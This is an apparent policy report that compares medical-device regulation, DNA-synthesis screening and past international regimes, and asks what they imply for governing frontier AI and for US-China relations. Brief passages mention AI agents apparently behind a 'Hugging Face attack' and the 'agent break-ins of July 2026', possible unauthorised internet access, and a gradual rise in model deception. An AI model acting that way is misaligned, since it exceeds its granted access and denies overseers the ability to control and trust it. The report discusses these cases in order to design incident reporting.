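OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their medical records and ask the chatbot to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic says something similar about its health product, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

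The exemption for professional software does not cover either company's products, because patients use them directly. The products stay outside the rules mainly because of their stated purpose. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA could disregard the disclaimer. The agency may infer a maker's intent from a product's design and from what the maker knows about its actual use. Martin and Peile say diagnosis is part of the intended use if OpenAI knows that people ask about an unexplained rash and builds nothing to stop them.

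That reading of the law is reasonable, but it would apply broadly, because people also describe their symptoms to ordinary chatbots and search engines, and the companies know it. The FDA has so far not regulated general chatbots, so a program that only reads retinal scans goes through review, while a general model that many more people consult about their health does not.

### Authorisation in the United States

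The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About three quarters are for radiology. They came through three routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | 1,553 |
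| De Novo | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk | It is safe and effective under suitable controls | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence, often from trials | 21 |

About 96% of the devices took the 510(k) route, which usually needs no new clinical trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared up to December 2025. It found a registered prospective trial for only 34 devices, and a study of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for three. The search may have missed some trials. A device can also be accurate without a trial, but a program that finds more tumours does not necessarily help patients live longer.

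Mesko also writes that no authorised device uses generative AI, but this seems to be out of date. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared diabetes software from UpDoc, which the company describes as the first such product in which patients talk to a large language model. The software collects a patient's readings by voice or chat and passes on new instructions, but it follows a treatment plan set by a health professional.

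Makers often want to retrain a model after authorisation, but a significant change normally requires a new application. They can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect, how they will test them and what results each change must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. For example, the plan for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A retrained version that passes this test can go straight to customers, unless it also looks for tumours, because that is a new intended use.

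The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Frontier developers update their models frequently, so such a plan would suit them better than a new application for each update. They would first have to agree with a regulator on what to test.

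### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The paper that Covington analyses, published on 18 August 2026, proposes judging the risk of generative AI by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of an error. It also raises the question of whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as medical devices.

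Under one proposal, a frontier developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily file information about a model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device, but nobody would have to evaluate the underlying model. Oversight under DORA has a similar gap when a bank buys a model through a vendor.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion only and does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional association for regulatory affairs. The FDA has made AI a guidance priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but Covington warns that formal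 policy could still be years away.

### The European route

In the EU, private auditors called notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. Governments appoint them, and a manufacturer needs a certificate from one before it can sell any device above the lowest risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is almost always above that class.

The AI Act treats AI devices that need such a certificate as high-risk. Their makers will have much the same duties as developers of credit-scoring software, including checks on training data, but for medical devices these duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments that set this date took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports.

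The rules may change further. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and that reform was still pending when the new dates were agreed. Makers complain that they have to prove the same thing twice. The complaint is fair as far as paperwork goes, since device law already requires risk management and clinical evidence, but device law covers training data in less detail than the AI Act does.

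### Deadlines, and a duty to report near misses

Both systems require manufacturers to report failures after sale:

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent danger to public health | 5 working days, if the maker must act to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was unexpected |
| Failure that hurt nobody but could kill or seriously injure | 30 days | 15 days |

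American hospitals must report a death linked to a medical device within ten working days. The EU's AI Act adds little for medical devices, since its incident rules cover only breaches of fundamental rights and leave injuries to existing device law.

The last row of the table has no real equivalent in the laws on frontier models, which mostly apply only after actual harm. American device makers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. EU device law covers incidents that "might have led" to such harm.

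Copying that wording into the laws on frontier models would not be enough, though. A device malfunctions when it fails to do what its maker says it does, but a general model has no such specification. OpenAI's agents were supposed to hack, so its staff did not treat the alerts before the Hugging Face attack as a failure. A near-miss rule for frontier models would therefore need to list the events that count, such as any unauthorised internet access.

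### How well the reports detect AI failures

American reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports about machine learning devices from 2015 to 2021. About 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm, and 16% described actual harm. Poor input data, such as a blurred scan, contributed to 82% of the events. User mistakes accounted for only 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm as device faults. The duty to report harmless failures evidently works to some extent, since most of these reports would not exist without it.

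The reports often contain too little information about the AI itself. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged that AI may have contributed to the reported event in 108 (25%), while another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 devices to 943 reports in the MAUDE database from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. A few products accounted for most of the reports. Many failures of the other devices probably never reached the database, though those devices may have been remarkably reliable. MAUDE's categories are also poorly suited to AI devices. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers had to search for reports by manufacturer and product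 name, and the code they used for software problems covers both AI and ordinary software.

Some software failures can't be detected from one hospital's data. Suppose a stroke detector misses 10% of strokes, and an update raises that to 12%. A hospital that sees 400 strokes a year would expect 40 misses before the update and 48 after it. The yearly number varies by about six through chance alone, so the hospital's doctors have little reason to suspect the software. Across a hundred such hospitals, misses would rise from 4,000 to 4,800, while chance variation would be only about 60. Anyone who saw all the scans would quickly notice the increase. MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, would probably not reveal it, because the database doesn't record how often each device is used and, as *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes, many events may go unreported.

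Incident reporting under SB 53 and the AI Act could have the same weakness. Incident reports work well for events that people notice, but to catch a gradual loss of accuracy or a slow rise in deceptive behaviour, an authority would need regular data on how a model performs when nothing seems wrong.

### The International Medical Device Regulators Forum

Device regulators coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which they set up in 2011. Its members include the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Brazil, Russia and China. It has no treaty and cannot bind anyone. China joined in 2013, chaired the forum in 2018 and led its work on the clinical evaluation of devices. American and Chinese officials work on AI together there, as they do in the Financial Stability Board, without having had to negotiate a new arrangement.

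In January 2025 the forum published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025), which sets out ten principles. These include understanding the intended use, training on data that represent the patients, keeping test data separate from training data, assessing how well doctors perform together with the software, and monitoring models in use. According to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025), the principles are practically identical to those that the American, British and Canadian regulators issued in 2021. China and Russia thus agreed to principles that three allied governments had issued a little over three years earlier. Agreement was easier because any competent developer would accept the principles, and the text reveals nothing about any country's models.

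Each member decides whether to adopt the principles. The FDA says on its website that they can inform development, but it does not present them as a legal requirement. China has had its own review guidelines for AI devices since 2022. A more detailed IMDRF draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), maps the principles onto each stage of a product's life and may give regulators more to write into their rules.

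Members can also abandon an approach they have adopted. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew 2017 guidance that had adopted the forum's approach to the clinical evaluation of software, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). But the decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still lists the forum's document among the policies the agency intends to follow. The withdrawal may therefore change little in practice, but no other member had a say in it.

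The forum has been more useful on incidents. Its shared problem codes let regulators compare failures across countries, and it runs a voluntary scheme in which regulators confidentially warn one another about dangerous devices. None of the AI reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU feeds into even a voluntary scheme like this.

### What device rules do for extreme AI risk

Medical device law shows that governments can enforce testing before sale and monitoring afterwards without stopping an industry. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. However, device law does almost nothing directly about extreme AI risk.

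Medical device reviewers assess whether a product is safe and effective for its stated purpose, and no applicant lists making weapons as that purpose. A diabetes assistant built on a frontier model could pass every check while someone else used the same model to plan work on a pathogen. Device law also doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Its testing methods depend on a product having a narrow purpose. A stroke detector can be tested on scans with known answers, but no comparable set of cases exists for everything a general model might do.

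### Screening synthetic DNA orders

The nearest rule on biological misuse comes from a different field, DNA synthesis. An AI model can give instructions for building a virus, but the builder also needs genetic material, and many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they check the customer's identity and reason for wanting the material before shipping it. This works whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. Screening also happens much earlier than governments' reports of dangerous outbreaks under the International Health Regulations.

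Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice, with government guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the Biden administration then tied it to research funding. OSTP, the White House science office, issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as part of Biden's order on AI. Under the framework, laboratories with federal funding for life sciences were to buy only from suppliers that screen. A supplier willing to lose those customers could still skip screening, and privately funded buyers had no duty to use a supplier that screened.

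The future of that rule is uncertain. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They had not done so by July 2026, eleven months after the deadline, according to the policy site Legis1. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's ASPR still promises an update once a new framework exists. The old framework would have become stricter in October 2026, when suppliers were to start screening for sequences that make an organism more harmful or toxic, even if they do not come from a pathogen on the government's control list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

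Voluntary screening has a poor record of stopping determined buyers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI can also help dangerous orders evade screening. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers and screening companies fixed the problem quickly because they cooperated, but the fix only helps suppliers that install the update.

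Pressure for a binding rule is growing. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that a mandate would protect American suppliers, because competitors that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology law. With rules in both markets, few large suppliers would have a reason not to screen, though a customer elsewhere could still order from a company that sells to neither market.

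## Have partial arrangements grown into comprehensive regimes before?

DNA screening, now voluntary, may yet be required by law. Supporters of partial AI arrangements hope for a similar progression on a larger scale, from warnings and shared tests to binding limits that every major power accepts. Governments made this progression on the ozone layer, following a research agreement with limits that every country has now ratified. But they have left the ban on biological weapons without inspectors for half a century.

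### The case for starting small

*Building blocks* (Stewart, Oppenheimer and Rudyk, 2017) proposes advancing climate policy through small groups of governments, companies and charities that cut emissions while pursuing other benefits, such as cheaper energy. It describes three ways to organise this. A club reserves its benefits for members who follow its rules. A linkage strategy adds the new aim to an organisation set up for another purpose, as when the Financial Stability Board took up AI. A government or company that dominates a market can also set a rule that others must follow to stay in business, which is roughly how the EU's AI Act reaches American developers.

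Small initiatives do little harm if they fail, so participants can experiment and learn what they give up by exercising restraint. Regular contact also builds trust. In an earlier paper, *A new strategy for global climate protection*, the same three researchers argued that such initiatives would help secure an eventual global agreement.

However, Stewart and colleagues expect much less from groups whose members gain only a good reputation or some shared information. They cite Jessica Green's finding that groups that measure and disclose carbon emissions can spread a standard, but will not move from measuring emissions to limiting them unless governments regulate. The network of AI testing institutes and the summit pledges look more like these groups than like true clubs, so even this optimistic theory gives little reason to expect them to produce binding limits by themselves.

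In *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, Bodansky and Diringer (2010) write that regimes often grow gradually because governments need time to agree that a problem exists, want to try a rule before making it binding, and trust an institution only after watching it work. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, had issued nine judgments by 1970. Forty years later it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, and every member state accepted its authority. Bodansky and Diringer add that such growth is not inevitable and that some regimes move backwards.

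Keohane and Victor are more cautious than the supporters of small agreements who often cite them. In a 2010 lecture, Keohane said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better than a regime complex, which was the best available under the politics of the time. Keohane and Victor list six tests for a complex: whether its parts fit together, whether anyone holds members to account, whether members comply, whether the rules are clear, whether it can survive shocks and whether it follows the science. The climate complex ranked low on all six. They thought it could still become a comprehensive regime if the main governments' preferences converged. On their account, small agreements grow when governments' preferences converge, but may do little to cause that convergence.

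### The case against

Critics worry most about forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the institution most likely to give the answer it wants, or creates a new institution. In *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, Drezner (2007) argues that this mainly benefits great powers, because they are better able to create institutions and enforce their rules. Overlapping rules also make cheating harder to identify, since a government that breaks one rule can claim to be following another.

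Drezner's argument is discouraging, but one of his supporting examples is less so. Research by Emilie Hafner-Burton found that human rights clauses in American and European trade deals changed behaviour more than United Nations treaties did. The great powers had moved the issue to a forum that suited them, and the rules worked better there. Drezner allowed for such benefits in Cato Unbound's *The “Thickening” of Global Government* (2007), suggesting that institutions might improve if they had to compete for members.

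Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, add two concerns about small agreements. An early partial success may reduce outsiders' incentive to join. Like-minded countries in a small group also have fewer concessions to trade with one another, which may make a larger bargain harder to reach. But they object mainly to divided systems in which major powers back rival institutions with conflicting rules, and they consider several closely integrated agreements around one core treaty a realistic second-best.

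*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines what the alternative, a central body, would offer for AI. Such a body can be powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. But large bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

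Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, partly because it might block better efforts. They also give supporters of small agreements their best example outside environmental policy, the WTO, which grew out of the looser General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller trade deals, though this took decades.

*Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Forum shopping generally weakens cooperation where institutions can substitute for one another, but the effect is different where they do different jobs. A US-China incident channel and a network of testing institutes do different jobs, so a government could not easily use one as an excuse to avoid the other. Two rival bodies that both write safety standards for frontier models would be more of a problem.

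### Ozone: from research to a worldwide phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments took thirteen years to agree on limits, then kept adding to them.

| Year | Agreement | What governments added |
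|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Joint research and monitoring, without limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century, and a ban on CFC trade with outsiders |
| 1990 | London Amendment | A complete phase-out, more chemicals and a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992–1999 | Three further amendments | More chemicals and a licensing system for trade |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs |

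Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. On 16 September 2009, the protocol and the Vienna Convention became the first treaties in United Nations history to reach universal ratification, according to the UN Ozone Secretariat's *Treaties and Decisions*. Consumption of the controlled chemicals has fallen by more than 97%, according to InforMEA, a United Nations treaty database.

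The Vienna Convention took effect only in 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so its legal force cannot explain this growth. But its negotiators had created a forum and a habit of joint research, which probably made the protocol quicker to write.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to American self-interest. The US government estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Its economists found that preventing these deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Cutting CFCs was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

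The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, published in 1985, gave the public a frightening image of the danger. In 1986 DuPont, which had almost a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, publicly backed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont did so because CFCs earned it little profit by then, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that few companies could make.

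DuPont expected these substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but CFCs accounted for only a small share of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $600 refrigerator contained $3 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $27, or less than 5%, to the refrigerator's price.

The history of CFC regulation supports both sides of the academic dispute. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Public interest then faded, a proposal for wider limits stalled, and in the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The ban seems to have relieved pressure for stronger limits for some years, although new scientific estimates had also predicted less damage. But American producers also lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, mainly to European competitors that could still supply CFCs for spray cans. Sunstein points out that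 the ban left American producers with less to lose from international rules and more reason to develop substitutes. It thus helped to create an industry that later supported further action.

The trade ban gave outsiders a reason to join. The protocol's *Article 4*, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, originally required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. The current text extends the ban to chemicals added later. Brack reports that some negotiators mainly wanted to increase membership, while others wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

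Such a ban can lead more countries to join an agreement as its membership grows. Suppose a country gains 10 units a year by staying outside but loses 0.2 units of trade for each country that joins. With 24 members, it loses 4.8 units, less than it gains, so it stays out. With more than 50 members, it loses more than it gains, so it joins, which increases the loss for every country still outside.

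Trade pressure was not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. Biermann and colleagues note that, of the 13 developing countries where CFC use appeared to be rising fastest, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined after two years. In 1990 members created a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In an analysis of the 1990 changes, Gallagher also points to tighter monitoring and enforcement.

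Outsiders can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Climate negotiators used a similar design, with a general convention in 1992 and binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It worked less well because the costs and benefits were different. Sunstein writes that influential studies at the time suggested Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, and the United States never ratified it. DeSombre (2000) calls the Montreal experience "remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, and the contrast with Kyoto supports that description.

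### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began operating on 30 August. It carried typed messages because a spoken conversation would have been easier to misunderstand.

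Major arms control agreements followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The timing makes it hard to credit the hotline, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests on 5 August 1963, more than three weeks before the line worked. They had been negotiating about tests since 1958. The missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, and public anger about radioactive fallout was growing. These pressures explain the test ban better than the hotline does, and the crisis also led to the hotline itself.

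The missile limits also depended on satellite monitoring, which a hotline could not have replaced. By 1972 each side could count the other's launchers this way, so neither had to admit inspectors or trust the other's word. The 1972 agreements prohibited interference with such monitoring.

The hotline did grow as a warning system. American and Soviet leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when their fleet movements might have caused alarm. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The US-China AI channel comes with no such duty so far. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments added permanent centres to exchange routine notifications about missiles.

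The hotline has outlasted many of the arms control agreements that followed it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### The duty to report outbreaks within 24 hours

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted common rules on the international spread of disease in 1951. By the 1990s these rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments began talks on a revision in 1995 but finished it only after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which China was slow to disclose.

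The revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007 and bind 196 countries. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event may be an international emergency. The government considers whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions, and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes. The WHO can also act on news reports and ask a government to confirm them. The regulations don't provide for fines or for inspectors with a right of entry.

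COVID-19 tested these rules. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked China for information the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, although the regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply. They confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

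The duty to notify therefore worked poorly, but the WHO's right to use other sources gave it an early start. An authority for AI incidents would benefit from the same right, since outside researchers and victims have revealed several such incidents. It would still need governments to act on its warnings. In 2021, an independent panel reviewing the pandemic called February 2020 a lost month, because many countries waited to see what would happen even after the WHO had declared an emergency.

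The regulations also do little to protect countries that report promptly. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and dozens of governments responded by restricting travel from southern Africa. Such restrictions give health ministers a reason to wait for more data before reporting.

WHO members have continued to add rules. In 2024 they created a higher alert level for pandemics, and in 2025 they adopted a separate pandemic agreement. But the United States, one of the most important participants, rejected the 2024 changes and left the WHO in January 2026.

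### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and nearly 190 countries have joined. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then broke it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected that the programme existed but had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

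Members have tried to fill this gap. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual information about their laboratories, but only about half of them usually send it. They began negotiating a system of inspections in the mid-1990s. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could make both arguments about inspections of their models. In 2022 members set up a working group to revisit the subject, but it failed to agree on a package in December 2024.

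Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, many of the same governments gave inspectors access to chemical plants and agreed to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Inspectors can trace the large amounts of known ingredients that a chemical arsenal requires, whereas a biological weapon can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. The lack of a workable inspection method for biological weapons therefore explains much of the difference, though the end of the Cold War also made the chemical agreement easier to reach.

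### Cyber norms: more participants, no binding rules

In 1998 Russia first proposed that the United Nations discuss the security of information technology. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

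The next round of talks collapsed in 2017. In 2018 the United Nations set up two groups. Russia proposed one, which was open to every country, and the United States proposed the other, which was limited to 25. This was forum shopping as Drezner describes it, but it did less damage than his theory might suggest. In 2021 both groups endorsed the 2015 norms, and in 2025 governments agreed to continue in a single permanent forum. More than a hundred countries have named contacts whom other countries can call after a cyberattack.

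The talks have gained participants and a permanent forum, but the norms remain voluntary, with no inspectors and no agreed penalty for violations. A government can reject an accusation by disputing the technical evidence, much of which its accusers prefer to keep secret.

### Military lines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese militaries expanded their arrangements over time, starting maritime safety talks in 1998, setting up a direct telephone link in 2008 and agreeing in 2014 on rules for encounters at sea. But in August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

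In February 2023 Beijing refused the call about the balloon, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks. That June it refused a meeting between the two defence ministers, while the Chinese minister was under American sanctions. Contacts resumed after the two presidents met in November.

The lines worked technically, but Beijing refused to answer them as a diplomatic protest, so adding more lines would not have helped. Moscow and Washington had learned from a near-catastrophe that each needed the other to answer, but Washington and Beijing had no comparable experience.

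### Conditions that favour growth

Five conditions help to distinguish the ozone treaties from the arrangements that stalled. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Case | Few producers | Affordable substitute | Visible compliance | Trade penalty for outsiders | Shared shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grew into a comprehensive regime |
| US-Soviet arms control | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Grew, then shrank |
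| Health regulations | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partial success |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | No | No | No | Stalled |
| Cyber norms | No | No | Partly | No | No | Gained participants only |
| AI in 2026 | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly | Partly | Undecided |

The table omits the military lines because most of these conditions concern limits on a product or activity. In the other cases, being able to see whether parties comply appears to matter most. Governments had other weapons and little need for biological ones, yet they still could not agree on inspections. The superpowers limited their missiles without any trade penalty because the missiles could be counted.

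These cases cannot prove much, however. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, but the table covers only five precedents. The outcomes also influenced the choice of cases and probably the scores. Someone scoring ozone in 1980, seven years before the Montreal Protocol, would have given it a low score because the known substitutes were too toxic or expensive, Europe opposed limits, and there was no trade ban or ozone hole. Governments then created the trade penalty themselves, so it was partly a result of the regime's growth as well as a cause.

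Looking only at successful regimes also makes growth seem more common than it is. Biermann and colleagues cite a count of more than 700 multilateral environmental agreements. Suppose 20 of them had become comprehensive regimes, and all 20 had started small. Every comprehensive regime would then have begun as a partial arrangement, but a new partial arrangement would have only about a 3% chance of becoming one.

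### How AI scores

Only a few companies in two countries build the most capable models, and Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that the supply of computing power was also highly concentrated. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated, but AI capabilities spread more easily than CFC production did, because anyone can download an open model whose hacking skills trail those of closed models by only a few months.

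Developers can give up some dangerous abilities without losing much. For example, a public chatbot that refuses to help with dangerous virus research remains useful to almost everyone. A general limit on capability means a much greater loss, because nothing else offers the same economic and military advantages.

Compliance is the weakest point because there is no equivalent of an air sample for checking it. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot tell from their electricity use whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

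The EU can already exclude an AI model from its market, and governments could restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that reject common safety rules. No agreement on extreme AI risk imposes such a trade penalty yet. One that did would also need to give countries a way to regain access, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone did. According to Brack, a country that stayed outside the protocol could avoid its trade ban by showing that it met the limits.

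The agent break-ins of July 2026 alarmed governments but hurt nobody. They could still serve as a shared shock, since the ozone hole also had no known victims when scientists announced it. But the ozone hole persuaded people that a particular product was responsible and that replacing it would help. The break-ins have not produced similar agreement about which AI development to restrict.

Sunstein's explanation suggests that partial arrangements are most likely to grow where governments have their own reasons to act, whatever other countries do. Governments have such reasons to protect model weights from theft and to keep the best hacking tools away from criminals. The United States restricted two developers' models in June 2026 without waiting for a treaty. An agreement on such measures could begin with what several governments already want to do at home. A limit on training new frontier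 models is much less attractive, at least to a government that believes it can win the race.

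## How rivalry between the United States and China affects these arrangements

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an arrangement on extreme AI risk that excludes either country leaves out some of the main developers. Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power, and each fears falling behind the other. That fear affects how they deal with each other, with other countries and with their own companies.

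### What Washington wants

The Trump administration wants to keep America's lead in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips and models to friendly countries and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent explained the renewed AI talks in May 2026 by saying the United States could hold them because "we are in the lead". He also said it would put American practices and values into AI models and spread them worldwide.

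Export controls on chips are the main tool for keeping that lead. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022. In December 2025 Trump partly relaxed the controls by allowing sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, on the condition that the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders, AsiaOne reported.

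### What Beijing wants

China bought fewer H200 chips than it could have. Fudan University explains that the testing requirement raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting the terms would have meant recognising Washington's authority over China's supply chain. Beijing would rather build its own chips. Chinese designs already made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, and DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.

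China argues that the United Nations should be the centre of AI governance, but it has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China, the founders are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

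WAICO is independent of the United Nations, although its founding agreement includes a promise to uphold the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The article mentions no duty to test models or report incidents. The firmest offer at the launch was about development. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

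### Five days in November 2026

On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company in Hangzhou can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there on chips that it could not legally import. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

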